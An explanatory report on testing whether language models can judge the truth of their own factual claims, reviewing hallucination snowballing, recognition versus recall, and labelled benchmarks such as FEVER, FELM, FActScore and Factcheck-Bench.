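# Testing whether language models can judge the factuality of their own claims about the world

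## What does it mean for a model to judge its own factual claims?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. Chatbots built on these models answer questions fluently, but some of the details they give are false. In this field, self-assessment means asking a model whether a statement it generated earlier is true. Researchers compare the model's judgments with labels from people who looked up the facts, to measure how many of its own errors the model finds and how often it rejects statements that were correct.

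Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether any US senator had ever represented New Hampshire and had the University of Pennsylvania as his alma mater. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, adding that he graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended law school at Pennsylvania. Hale did represent New Hampshire and attend Bowdoin, but the claim about Pennsylvania is false. The researchers then asked GPT-4 about each fact separately in a new session that didn't include the earlier answer. It confirmed that Hale had been a senator for New Hampshire, but denied that Pennsylvania was his alma mater and gave Bowdoin instead.

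Here GPT-4 rejected the false part of its own answer, but it did not always do so. It also answered the same question about North Carolina and Dartmouth College with Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina who never attended Dartmouth. When asked separately about Smith's education, GPT-4 confirmed Dartmouth and gave a graduation year. The right answer to all 500 of these senator questions was "no", and GPT-4 got 435 of them wrong. It later rejected the false claim in 323 of those cases, or 74%. A proper test also has to include true claims, because all 435 of these claims were false and a judge that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%.

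### The terms

Factuality, the subject here, is whether a claim agrees with established facts about the world, whatever text the model was given. Faithfulness is whether a text agrees with a particular document. Suppose a newspaper article gives the wrong years for a senator's term and a model summarises it. A summary that repeats the wrong years is faithful but not factual. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Factuality of Large Language Models*, point out that a text can also stray from its source and still be accurate, as a summary that silently corrected the years would. Writers blur this distinction when they use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. Some recent benchmarks test the two separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of models, has one test of what a model has stored, one of answering with a search engine and one of keeping to a supplied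 document, as well as a test with images.

The whole answer about Hale is a response, and a part of it, usually a sentence, is a segment. The last sentence contains at least three atomic claims, which are short statements that each hold one checkable fact: Hale graduated from Bowdoin, he did so in 1827, and he attended the law school at Pennsylvania. The split matters because we would have to mark the whole sentence false if we gave it a single verdict, even though two of the claims are true. Such sentences are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies averaged 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and about 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supports with facts that it does not.

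Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind splitting a text into claims: whether the reference source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, keeps all three. Equal weighting is the oddest, since getting a person's law school wrong then counts as much as getting their career wrong. Extracted claims are also harder to highlight on the screen for the reader than sentences, because they don't correspond to any particular stretch of the text, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *FELM*, a benchmark of labelled ChatGPT answers.

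The model that gives the verdict is the judge. When the judge also wrote the claim, its verdict is a self-assessment. A closed-book judge relies only on what it learned in training, while evidence-based checking gives the judge documents or a search engine. GPT-4's verdicts on Hale and Smith were closed-book self-assessments. A self-assessment doesn't require the judge to recognise the claim as its own. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the models in their experiments had no way to tell their own words from words someone else had given them.

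### Why a model might judge better than it writes

A model can write something it would reject a moment later, partly because it produces text one word (strictly, one token, or piece of text) at a time, and each new word has to fit the words already there. Zhang and colleagues also asked questions about prime numbers and flight connections, and across their experiments GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time. After a "Yes" to the New Hampshire question, the natural continuation is the name of a senator, but no correct name exists. The researchers call this snowballing, meaning that the first mistake leads to further false statements. When they told GPT-4 to think step by step, so that the reasoning came before the answer, it made no errors on the 500 senator questions. The model evidently had enough information to avoid the mistake, but answering first had kept it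 from using that information.

However, these questions were designed so that a model that quickly answered "yes" would have to invent a fact to support its answer. There is weaker evidence for the same mechanism in ordinary prose. In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, facts that came late in an answer were wrong more often than facts near the beginning. They suggest that earlier errors lead to later ones, but also that writers usually mention a person's nationality and profession first, so models have seen those facts more often. The biographies alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

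It is also easier to judge a finished claim than to answer an open question. People can often pick a name from a list when they cannot recall it, and psychologists have long treated recognition and recall as partly different processes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that language models are similar, because a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a sequence that can go wrong at every step. They tested this with 150 invented facts, such as a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease, because nobody can say how often a real fact occurred in a model's training data. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and, as training went on, asked the models both to produce the facts and to accept or reject proposed answers.

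Every model could recognise facts as true or false before it could produce the correct answers itself. In one small model, Phi-4 Mini, the ability to produce facts never caught up. Further training on unrelated material then reduced the models' ability to produce facts much more than their ability to recognise them.

GPT 5.4, a commercial model, showed the same gap on real facts. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These figures make the model look somewhat better at judging than it is, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right basketball score. Davidson and colleagues subtract the rate for guessing when they measure the gap. The verdicts are still useful.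 If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT 5.4 would accept the right score and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 times 0.88), and would do the reverse 2.4% of the time.

### Why it might not

The experimenters supplied the wrong basketball scores. In self-assessment, the wrong claims come from the model, which makes them harder to catch because the model produced them when it rated them as likely. If training has left a link between Willis Smith and Dartmouth, that link can lead the model to make the claim and then to judge it true. Asking again does not help, because nothing in the model contradicts the error. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible, which makes those answers harder to judge. A good score at rejecting other people's mistakes is therefore only indirect evidence about self-assessment.

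Facts that change cause a related problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new version of an invented fact, the models began to write the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training text didn't include a statement that the old answer was no longer true, and real news seldom includes one either. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of the effect with the weekly American music chart. Both rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

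Some of the shared error comes from the conversation rather than from what the model has stored, and that part is easier to remove. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York City, but answers Chicago and Boston when asked separately where they were born. The researchers had Meta's Llama 65B draft such lists, write questions to check each draft, answer them and then revise the list. In the first drafts, 17% of the names were correct. The share rose to 29% when the model answered the checking questions with its draft still in view, and to 36% when the draft was hidden. Hiding the draft also left fewer correct names per list, 0.38 on average compared with 0.59 in the first drafts, while wrong names fell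 from 2.95 to 0.68. This method keeps a model from copying a mistake in its draft, but it doesn't help with a mistake the model repeats in a fresh session, as GPT-4 did with the one about Willis Smith.

### Answering, knowing in advance, and judging

People who ask whether a model "knows what it knows" may be asking whether it can answer questions correctly, whether it can tell before answering if it will be right, or whether it can judge a claim it has already made. This report is about the third ability, and results about the other two do not settle whether a model has it.

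Kadavath and colleagues distinguish judging an answer from knowing in advance whether the model will answer correctly. To test judging, they showed a model a proposed answer and measured P(True), the probability it assigned to the answer being correct. They call this a question about the world, since the truth of the answer does not depend on who proposed it. To test knowing in advance, they trained models to estimate, from the question alone, their probability of answering correctly. This is meant to be a question about the model, but they concede that the estimate might only reflect how hard the question is for anyone.

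Small open models that answer similar shares of questions correctly can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested several models on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, before trying to improve them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 67.1% correctly and Llama-3.2-3B 63.5%. But Qwen declined less than 1% of the questions and got 32.2% wrong, while Llama declined 15.2% and got 21.4% wrong. Declining is only a rough sign that a model can tell in advance whether it knows the answer, because it also depends on how cautious the developers trained the model to be. Caution in answering also doesn't carry over to judging. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model that Davidson and colleagues tried, refused most questions about obscure basketball scores and lottery numbers, but it gave a verdict when they showed it a proposed answer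 to such a question.

Chen and colleagues want systems that mark the doubtful parts of an answer for the user, and the simplest such system would be the model itself, asked a second time. Asking again would have caught the error about Hale but missed the one about Smith, and worse, the user would have seen that false claim confirmed. Only outside evidence can help when a model endorses its own false claims.

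### Fact verification before chatbots

The task of labelling short claims as true or false predates today's chatbots. Its standard dataset is *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote single-fact claims based on sentences from the opening sections of popular articles, then altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that justified their choice.

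The annotators were told not to use their own knowledge. For example, they were to label the claim that Shakira is Canadian as lacking enough information, even when given a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. The label therefore records what Wikipedia's text establishes, which is a little narrower than what is true. The first automatic system searched for pages, selected sentences and compared them with the claim. It gave the right label 50.91% of the time, and 31.87% when it also had to find the right evidence.

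Two years later, *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020) removed the search step. It used BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. The program hid the final name in a claim and had BERT fill the gap. For the claim that Kuching is the capital of Sarawak, it hid "Sarawak", and BERT supplied the word correctly. The program then passed the completed sentence and the original claim to a second model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and a small classifier chose among the three FEVER labels.

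The method labelled 49% of the claims correctly. Guessing would give 33%, the FEVER organisers' baseline scored 48.8%, and the best systems that looked up evidence reached 68% and later 77%. The claims came from Wikipedia, which BERT had trained on, so the test was relatively easy for a model that couldn't look up evidence. Some failures had more to do with how the question was worded than with missing knowledge. When the year was removed from "Tim Roth was born in 1961", BERT filled the gap with "London", because Wikipedia uses "born in" for places and puts birth years in brackets after the name.

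BERT judged claims that people had written, so this was closed-book checking, not self-assessment. Kadavath and colleagues tested self-assessment in 2022, mostly with short answers that a program can compare with an answer key. A chatbot's long answer has no answer key, so someone has to decide which of its claims are true.

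## How are the claims in a model's answer labelled true or false?

A chatbot can write an answer in seconds for a fraction of a cent, but a person may need half an hour to check it. Chen and colleagues paid 50 cents in total for the ChatGPT answers in FELM. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), checking a single claim cost about $7.50. Datasets of labelled answers are therefore small, and their builders have to decide where to put their effort. They can label whole sentences or the separate claims inside them, and check whether a claim is true or only whether a particular source supports it.

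### Building FELM

Chen and colleagues began by collecting prompts from Quora, Twitter and standard tests such as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They wrote others themselves or had ChatGPT write them. The prompts cover world knowledge, science and technology, maths, reasoning, and a mixed domain of writing and recommendations. ChatGPT answered each prompt zero-shot, without worked examples to imitate. Chen and colleagues wanted errors that ChatGPT makes in ordinary use, unlike those in HaluEval, another benchmark from 2023, which models were deliberately led into making.

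They then cut the answers into segments. For most domains they used a standard program that splits text at the ends of sentences. Maths answers and recommendations are full of numbers, lists and formatting symbols that cause errors in such a program, so they had ChatGPT split those. They told it to make each segment understandable on its own and to ensure that the segments, joined together, exactly matched the original text. The segments averaged about 17 tokens. The researchers admit that no division is best for every reader.

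The labelling was harder because ChatGPT's answers came without citations, so the annotators had to find evidence themselves and recognise unreliable pages. Some answers were long, and some required understanding science or mathematics. Chen and colleagues first tried crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, but their labels were not good enough. Six expert annotators, including some of the paper's authors, did the work instead.

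Two of these experts labelled each answer independently, and one of the authors reviewed the result. If the two labels differed, the annotators and the reviewer discussed the case until they reached a decision. Another reviewer then went through the whole dataset. The authors also checked the linked pages in 100 random samples with reference links and judged them all reliable. This check covered only the quality of the sources, so an annotator could still have misread a reliable page.

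For each segment, the annotators recorded whether it contains a factual error and which web pages they relied on. If there was an error, they also wrote a comment explaining it and chose one of four types:

- A knowledge error is false or invented information. This is the most common type.
- A reasoning error is faulty logic. All errors in the maths and reasoning domains belong here.
- An irrelevant segment does not address the prompt. The paper's example is a question about a country where most people love playing rugby, and an answer that calls rugby a national passion in New Zealand.
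- A fooled error occurs when the model misses a joke or a false assumption in the prompt. Someone asks whether New Year's Day 2023 falls on a Friday the 13th, and ChatGPT confirms that it does.

The rugby example is odd, since New Zealand seems a reasonable answer to the question. It also shows that "error" in FELM is a little broader than "false", because a true statement can be labelled an error if it doesn't answer the user's question. A model that judged only whether such a statement was true would accept it, and the test would count that as a mistake.

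The paper's table of statistics lists 847 responses and 4,425 segments. Of the segments, 785 (18%) contain an error, and 33% of the responses have at least one segment with an error. The paper's running text gives 817 responses and 3,948 segments, and Chen and colleagues' web page for the project gives 4,427 segments. The table's figures are the best to use because the numbers for the five domains add up to its totals. World knowledge, the domain that matters most here, has 532 segments.

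### Counting supported claims

Chen and colleagues labelled segments because a program can highlight them, much as Wikipedia and Microsoft's Bing attach references to stretches of text. But a single label doesn't show how much of a segment is wrong.

Min and colleagues labelled atomic claims instead, which they call atomic facts. Their measure, FActScore, is a simple fraction:

score of an answer = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

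A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its answers, leaving out the prompts it declines. A claim is supported if it agrees with a chosen source, in this case the English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues define support relative to a source because sources can disagree, and they think claims should be checked against one that the user trusts.

The dataset covers 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from four regions and five levels of fame. ChatGPT, the older model InstructGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot with a search engine, each wrote a biography of every person. InstructGPT then drafted a list of the facts in each biography. Annotators corrected the list, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, marked each fact as Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant.

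This cost about $4 per biography, or roughly 12 cents per fact for ChatGPT, far less than the $7.50 per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. The difference is partly because the checkers could find most of what they needed on the subject's Wikipedia page, and because 90% of the data had only one checker per item.

ChatGPT scored 58.3%, InstructGPT 42.5% and Perplexity 71.5%. These are the percentages of claims that Wikipedia supports, which may differ from the percentages that are true, because annotators used Not-supported both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims that it doesn't mention. For example, Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. Neither Wikipedia page mentions the other, so the fact-checker marked the claim as unsupported. Inferring that a claim is false because Wikipedia doesn't mention it is reasonable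 for a famous film, but less so for a person about whom Wikipedia has little information. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people, they found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere.

The Irrelevant label also affects the score. A sentence in one biography said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television shows. Annotators split the sentence into eight facts. They could confirm her appearance in only one show, *ASAP*, and marked the other two appearances as unsupported. They marked the statements that those two programmes are TV shows as irrelevant, because these matter only if she appeared in them.

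Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator of the score, as the published percentages show. With declined prompts included in the total, 50.0% of ChatGPT's results were supported, 27.5% were unsupported and 8.3% were irrelevant. Dividing 50.0 by the sum of these three figures gives the reported score of 58.3%. Without the irrelevant facts, ChatGPT would have scored about 65%. Perplexity, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person, would have risen from 71.5% to about 85%.

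A model can also score well by saying little. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore does not penalise this omission, but that hardly matters for a test of self-assessment, where the judge evaluates only the claims the answer makes.

### Labelling the steps in between

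An automatic fact-checker can label a true claim false because it split the sentence badly, searched for the wrong thing or misread a good source. The final verdict alone doesn't show which error occurred, so Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Factcheck-Bench*, labelled each stage of the fact-checking as well as the claims, sentences and whole answers.

Their procedure has eight steps:

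1. Split the answer into sentences and the sentences into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer.
3. Set aside whatever is not worth checking, such as opinions.
4. Collect evidence for each remaining claim.
5. Mark each piece of evidence as fully supporting the claim, partly supporting it, refuting it or irrelevant to it.
6. Decide from the evidence whether the claim is true, false or impossible to settle, and so whether it needs correcting.
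7. Correct or delete the false claims.
8. Merge everything into a new answer.

The "partial support" label is needed because splitting an answer into claims never works perfectly. For the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, a page might confirm that he is the CEO without mentioning the other two roles. That claim could be split further, but some phrases belong together. The researchers give the example of a recipe instruction to cook "eggs and sugar", where separate claims about the eggs and the sugar would make little sense.

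Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, worked in pairs, and a third person joined each pair when they compared their judgments of the evidence. The annotators started from a first draft made by software. ChatGPT split the answers into claims and wrote search queries, and a ranking program picked the five most relevant passages that Google returned for each claim. Annotating a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half in an early trial without this help, while annotating an answer of 50 to 150 words with it took 15 to 30 minutes.

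The finished dataset has 94 ChatGPT answers, containing 311 sentences and 678 claims. The annotators thought 661 of the claims worth checking and found 472 of them true and 159 false, with 30 left undecided. About a quarter of the checked claims were false, but this doesn't measure how often ChatGPT made errors at the time, because Wang and colleagues looked for bad answers. They started with errors that users had posted on Twitter and added answers that an automatic check had scored below 20%. The large number of errors makes the dataset useful for testing judges.

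The work is slow because most of the passages that the software finds are irrelevant. Of 3,305 passages, 2,057 had nothing to do with the claim and only 161 refuted one. The annotators could settle 439 claims with these passages and had to search by hand for the other 222. They needed a manual search for 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) but only 125 of the 472 true ones (26%), probably because people write about things that happened. A biographer of John P. Hale will mention that he attended Bowdoin, but has no reason to add that he never studied at Pennsylvania.

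Starting from a machine's draft can also influence the annotators. In 211 of the 277 sentences with something to check, their final list had the same number of claims as ChatGPT's. Where the numbers differed, ChatGPT had usually split the sentence into more claims. Wang and colleagues point out that the agreement may be high because the annotators were editing ChatGPT's list rather than writing their own.

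### One sentence under three schemes

In an example from *Factcheck-Bench*, a user asks who the king of Canada is. According to one sentence of the model's answer, Elizabeth II was the head of a "Republic of Canada" in 2021 and also reigned over "15 other Commonwealth realms". Wang and colleagues split this sentence into three claims and give five pieces of evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
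|---|---|---|
| Canada is a republic | five refute it | false |
| The head of Canada in 2021 was Queen Elizabeth II | one supports it fully, two partly, two are irrelevant | true |
| Elizabeth II was the queen of 15 Commonwealth realms other than Canada | one supports it fully, two partly, two are irrelevant | true |

The last claim needed rewriting to name Canada, because readers can't tell which countries "15 other Commonwealth realms" refers to without knowing which realm is excluded.

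In FELM, the sentence would be one segment, labelled "contains an error". The annotator would probably classify this as a knowledge error, explain that Canada is a monarchy and link to a supporting page. Under FActScore, with the same split and Wikipedia as the source, two of the three facts would be supported, so the sentence would score 67%. That number depends on the split. If someone also extracted the claim that Elizabeth II was a queen, the score would rise to 75%, although the sentence would be no more accurate.

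*Factcheck-Bench* keeps the three verdicts, the evidence and a correction. Correction is difficult even in the paper's own example. It lists the claim about the republic as one to delete, but the revised answer still contains the words "Republic of Canada".

When a model judges individual claims, Chen and colleagues score the result against FELM's segment labels by counting a segment as correct only if all of its claims are correct. Longer segments are therefore more likely to count as incorrect. If 5% of claims were false and the errors fell at random, about 19% of segments with four claims would contain an error (1 − 0.95⁴).

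The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims will wrongly flag about 19% of correct segments containing four claims. A judge can also get credit for the wrong reason. Suppose it accepts the false claim that Canada is a republic but rejects the true claim about the 15 other realms. The rule then flags the sentence, and because the human label also marks the sentence as containing an error, the test counts the flag as correct. Labels on individual claims would have exposed both mistakes.

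### Making claims understandable on their own

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual automatic procedure, in which one model splits each sentence into claims, a search module finds evidence and another model gives the verdict. The search module and the verdict model work on one claim at a time, so each claim has to name the people and things it is about instead of using pronouns. Rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone is called decontextualisation.

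Even replacing a pronoun can change whether a claim is true. The answer about Canada also calls the country a constitutional monarchy and says that "as such, it does not have a king". Wang and colleagues say that "it" could stand for Canada or for constitutional monarchies. The claim about Canada was true while Elizabeth II reigned and became false when Charles III succeeded her, but the claim about constitutional monarchies was always false. In their example, Wang and colleagues use the second reading, mark the claim as false and note that it is sensitive to time.

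Splitting an answer into claims can also lose information. Chen and colleagues show their judges an example answer about nuclear power, in which the United States has the most reactors, "followed by France, China, Japan, and Russia". The extracted claims keep the ranks of the first two countries, but describe the other three only as each having a significant number of reactors. If the answer had put those three in the wrong order, no claim on the list would be false.

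How often this happens depends on the text and on how strictly the claims are checked. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers, including biographies. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) could not be understood on their own. The model had been told to write claims without pronouns, and it did well by that standard.

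*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that extracted claims can also lack other kinds of context. In one example, an answer says that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if nobody wanted gold jewellery any more. SAFE, an automatic fact-checker from 2024, extracted only the claim that the price could fall by that much. This claim has no pronoun to replace and looks complete, but it leaves out the condition in the model's answer.

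Four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to real users' prompts, and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous term and 6% made a comparison but omitted what was being compared. The list of claims for each answer also lacked, on average, 1.24 statements about how things were connected, such as that one event caused another. Biographies rarely need such statements, which may explain why the problem received little attention in earlier work on biographies.

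Liu and colleagues repair the list of claims before checking it. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing connections. If any of the three flags a claim, a model adds the missing context or writes the missing claim. To test whether completeness affects the verdicts, the researchers ran their automatic checker on incomplete claims before and after people had completed them. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the claims. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted claims rose, so a count based on incomplete claims makes a model look more accurate than it is.

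Their method left 22.5% of the claims incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE. Both figures are high because the researchers chose answers on which SAFE did badly. GPT-4o counted the incomplete claims and was also one of the three models that picked claims for repair, which could favour the new method. But this overlap cannot explain most of the improvement, because a version that used only the other two models left 26.3% incomplete.

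Context added to a claim may not match what the answer meant. *TriQua* (2026) compares several extraction methods on whether their claims can stand alone and whether they follow from the original text. VeriScore produced the most claims that could stand alone, but fewer of its claims followed from the text. Language models made these judgments, and the paper treats the results as a way to compare methods rather than as exact rates. Unfaithful rewrites are a particular problem when a model judges its own claims. If the rewriting model introduces an error, the judge is assessing a claim it didn't make, and rejecting that claim doesn't show whether it can find its own mistakes.

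### When the evidence does not settle a claim

FELM's annotators had to label every segment correct or incorrect. More recent datasets usually have a third label for claims that can't be settled from the evidence, but its definition varies from one dataset to another.

*FactBench* (Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks models' answers to prompts that real users typed. These answers contain many statements that nobody can look up, such as offers of further help. The paper's program, VERIFY, uses Meta's Llama 3 70B to split each answer into units and sort them by type. It keeps objective facts and claims that depend on context, such as the claim that the difference in memory speed between two graphics cards is "relatively small". It then adds any missing context to each unit and searches Google in five rounds, improving its queries as it goes. Finally, it labels the unit supported, unsupported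 or undecidable.

"Undecidable" covers several situations. A statement may be out of date or lack context, a web search may not be able to confirm it, or it may combine known facts in a plausible way that no source confirms. Bayat and colleagues count such a unit as half an error in what they call the hallucination score:

hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) ÷ √(all checkable units)

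Suppose an answer has 25 checkable units, two of them unsupported and four undecidable. Each undecidable unit counts as half an error, and the total is divided by the square root of the number of units, so the score is (2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.8. With the same problems spread over 100 units, the score would be 0.4. An ordinary percentage would fall to a quarter of its value instead of half, so using the square root means that correct statements in a long answer dilute its errors less.

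A model's style can also affect how many units are labelled undecidable. Llama 3.1 405B had a smaller share of unsupported units than the 70B version, but it had the largest share of undecidable ones among the four models compared. Bayat and colleagues attribute this to its frequent use of words like "solid" and "well-known", which search results can't confirm. The larger model's share of supported units was about equal to the smaller model's or lower.

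They also released human labels for 4,467 units from 160 answers. Annotators labelled each unit "factual" or "other", and "other" included both refuted claims and claims they could not settle. The labels can therefore show whether VERIFY recognises supported claims, but not whether it can tell a false claim from one the annotators could not settle.

Two works from 2026 give more exact rules. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators choose "Cannot tell from evidence" if the evidence is off topic, too vague, cut off or self-contradictory, or if it covers only part of the claim. As in FEVER, they may not use their own knowledge. They judge each claim once against Wikipedia and once against evidence from the web, so the same claim can be supported by one and undecided by the other. They also judge separately whether the claim, if true, would be relevant to the prompt.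 In FActScore, annotators either call a fact irrelevant or give a verdict on it, but not both.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three annotators label each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. If one finds support and the others find nothing, the claim counts as supported, because only the first has evidence to show. This rule makes sense when the relevant page is hard to find, but it also lets one annotator who misreads a page overrule two who were rightly unsure. The annotators also rate each claim's importance and mark the wrong words in refuted claims. Researchers can use the ratings to weight claims by importance, and could use the marked words for the kind of highlighting that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

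Anyone testing a judge on these labels has to decide how to treat the undecided claims. Counting them as false penalises a judge that accepts a true but obscure statement. Leaving them out makes the test less representative, because they are not a random sample. The 30 undecided claims in *Factcheck-Bench* mostly concern expert topics, such as genes and black holes, and private details of people and companies, such as personal awards and revenue. Readers would also have trouble checking these claims, so this is where a reliable judge would be most useful to them.

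## Why do claims about the world come closest to fact-checking?

FELM's annotators used the same form to assess a claim about a historical figure, a line of algebra and a recommended Python course. Of these tasks, only checking the claim about the historical figure resembles a professional fact-checker's daily work.

*Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study with ten professional fact-checkers, found that they follow well-defined and consistent steps. A team first collects candidate claims, decides which are worth checking and then looks for evidence, according to *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). The work ends with a verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *OpenFactCheck* (2024) that most fact-checking programs follow a similar sequence.

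One of FELM's examples fits this sequence. A user asked who was the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science, and ChatGPT answered that it was Barbara Liskov, at Stanford in 1968. The annotator linked to the Wikipedia page on Mary Kenneth Keller, who received hers in 1965. The claim about Liskov makes sense without the rest of the answer, and a public page independent of ChatGPT shows that it is false. (The annotator's comment calls Keller the first woman in the United States to earn the degree. This refutes ChatGPT's answer, though it doesn't quite prove that Keller was first in the world.) A judge that had never come across Keller could think about the claim at length without finding the mistake.

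### The five domains compared

Chen and colleagues define world knowledge as knowledge about specific things such as films, countries, dates, places and people. Most world-knowledge claims are like the one about Liskov. The table compares them with claims in FELM's other four domains.

| Domain | Segments | With an error | Can a claim stand alone? | What settles it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 532 | 147 (28%) | usually | public sources |
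| Science and technology | 683 | 101 (15%) | usually | public sources, sometimes calculation |
| Writing and recommendation | 1,586 | 267 (17%) | some can | public sources for details, nothing for advice |
| Reasoning | 1,025 | 148 (14%) | rarely | working through the problem |
| Mathematics | 599 | 122 (20%) | rarely | working through the problem |

Mathematics and reasoning are the furthest from fact-checking. The reasoning prompts are mostly school word problems, and the mathematics prompts cover algebra, counting and probability. For example, an answer might say that three tickets at £12 cost £36, and that a £10 discount brings the total to £26. The statement "the total is £26" depends on the prices in the question and on the line before it, so it can't be checked against an encyclopedia. Chen and colleagues therefore supply no references in these two domains. They don't extract atomic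 claims either, because the sentences depend too heavily on one another.

A judge can find errors in such answers by redoing the work. In another FELM example, ChatGPT had to say which of inch, kilogram, centimetre and yard doesn't belong, and it chose yard. Anyone who knows the four words can see that the answer should be kilogram, since the others measure length. If a model later catches this mistake, it may only have reasoned more carefully the second time. That explanation is less likely for the claim about Liskov. GPT-4 did find more world-knowledge errors when it reasoned before giving its verdict, so reasoning can help a model use facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

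Science falls in between. ChatGPT sometimes invents research papers, and a search can show whether a paper exists. But Chen and colleagues point out that scientific facts appear less often on the web than facts about famous people and places. A checker may also need training to understand the sources. This domain also includes exam questions on college chemistry and econometrics, some of which require a calculation.

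In writing and recommendation, it is often hard to find a claim to check. One prompt is for a dating profile of Mark Achbar based on his Wikipedia page. A fact-checker could look up any films listed in such a profile, but couldn't verify praise for his sense of humour. The answers are also long, averaging 211 tokens compared with 51 for world knowledge. Some of the errors have little to do with truth. When a user asked for online Python courses, ChatGPT's list included *Python Crash Course* by Eric Matthes, which the annotator marked as irrelevant because it is a book.

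### The world-knowledge questions

The world-knowledge part of FELM has 184 responses, and 46.2% of them contain at least one error. That is the highest share of the five domains, although these responses are short, with about three segments each.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this. A large part came from TruthfulQA categories such as sociology, economics, politics and law. TruthfulQA is designed to catch models that repeat false beliefs. Chen and colleagues added history and society questions from Quora, exam questions on US foreign policy, and examples from blogs and online collections of ChatGPT's failures. The 46.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT was wrong about ordinary factual questions in 2023.

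For *OpenFactCheck*, Wang and colleagues gave the same questions and two other sets to GPT-4 and two of Meta's LLaMA 2 models. An automatic checker called FacTool judged 89% to 94% of the claims in their answers to be true. That is well above the 72% of FELM's world-knowledge segments that are correct, but a segment counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. FacTool was also unreliable on this material. Tested against FELM's human labels, it flagged as false 54% of the false segments and 38% of the true ones.

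### Reuse as FELM-WK

Later researchers who wanted to test fact-checking programs used only the world-knowledge part of FELM, which they usually call FELM-WK. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, used it alongside SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and HoVER, whose claims take several steps of reasoning to check. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) used it in *FIRE* because they wanted claims that force a model to draw on knowledge from outside the text.

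*OpenFactCheck* uses FELM-WK beside *Factcheck-Bench* and FacTool-QA, a set of ChatGPT's answers to 50 knowledge questions:

| Dataset | Items | False | True | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 233 | 56 (24%) | 177 (76%) | none |
| FELM-WK | 532 | 147 (28%) | 385 (72%) | none |
| *Factcheck-Bench* | 678 | 159 (23%) | 472 (70%) | 47 (7%) |

The 47 items in the "neither" column are 30 claims that the annotators of *Factcheck-Bench* could not settle, 16 opinions and one item that isn't a claim. FELM-WK has no such items because its annotators had only two labels.

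*OpenFactCheck* gives each program a ready-made claim, so it tests the search for evidence and the verdict but not the extraction of claims. In FELM-WK, these "claims" are FELM's segments. Some contain several facts, and others make little sense without the preceding sentence.

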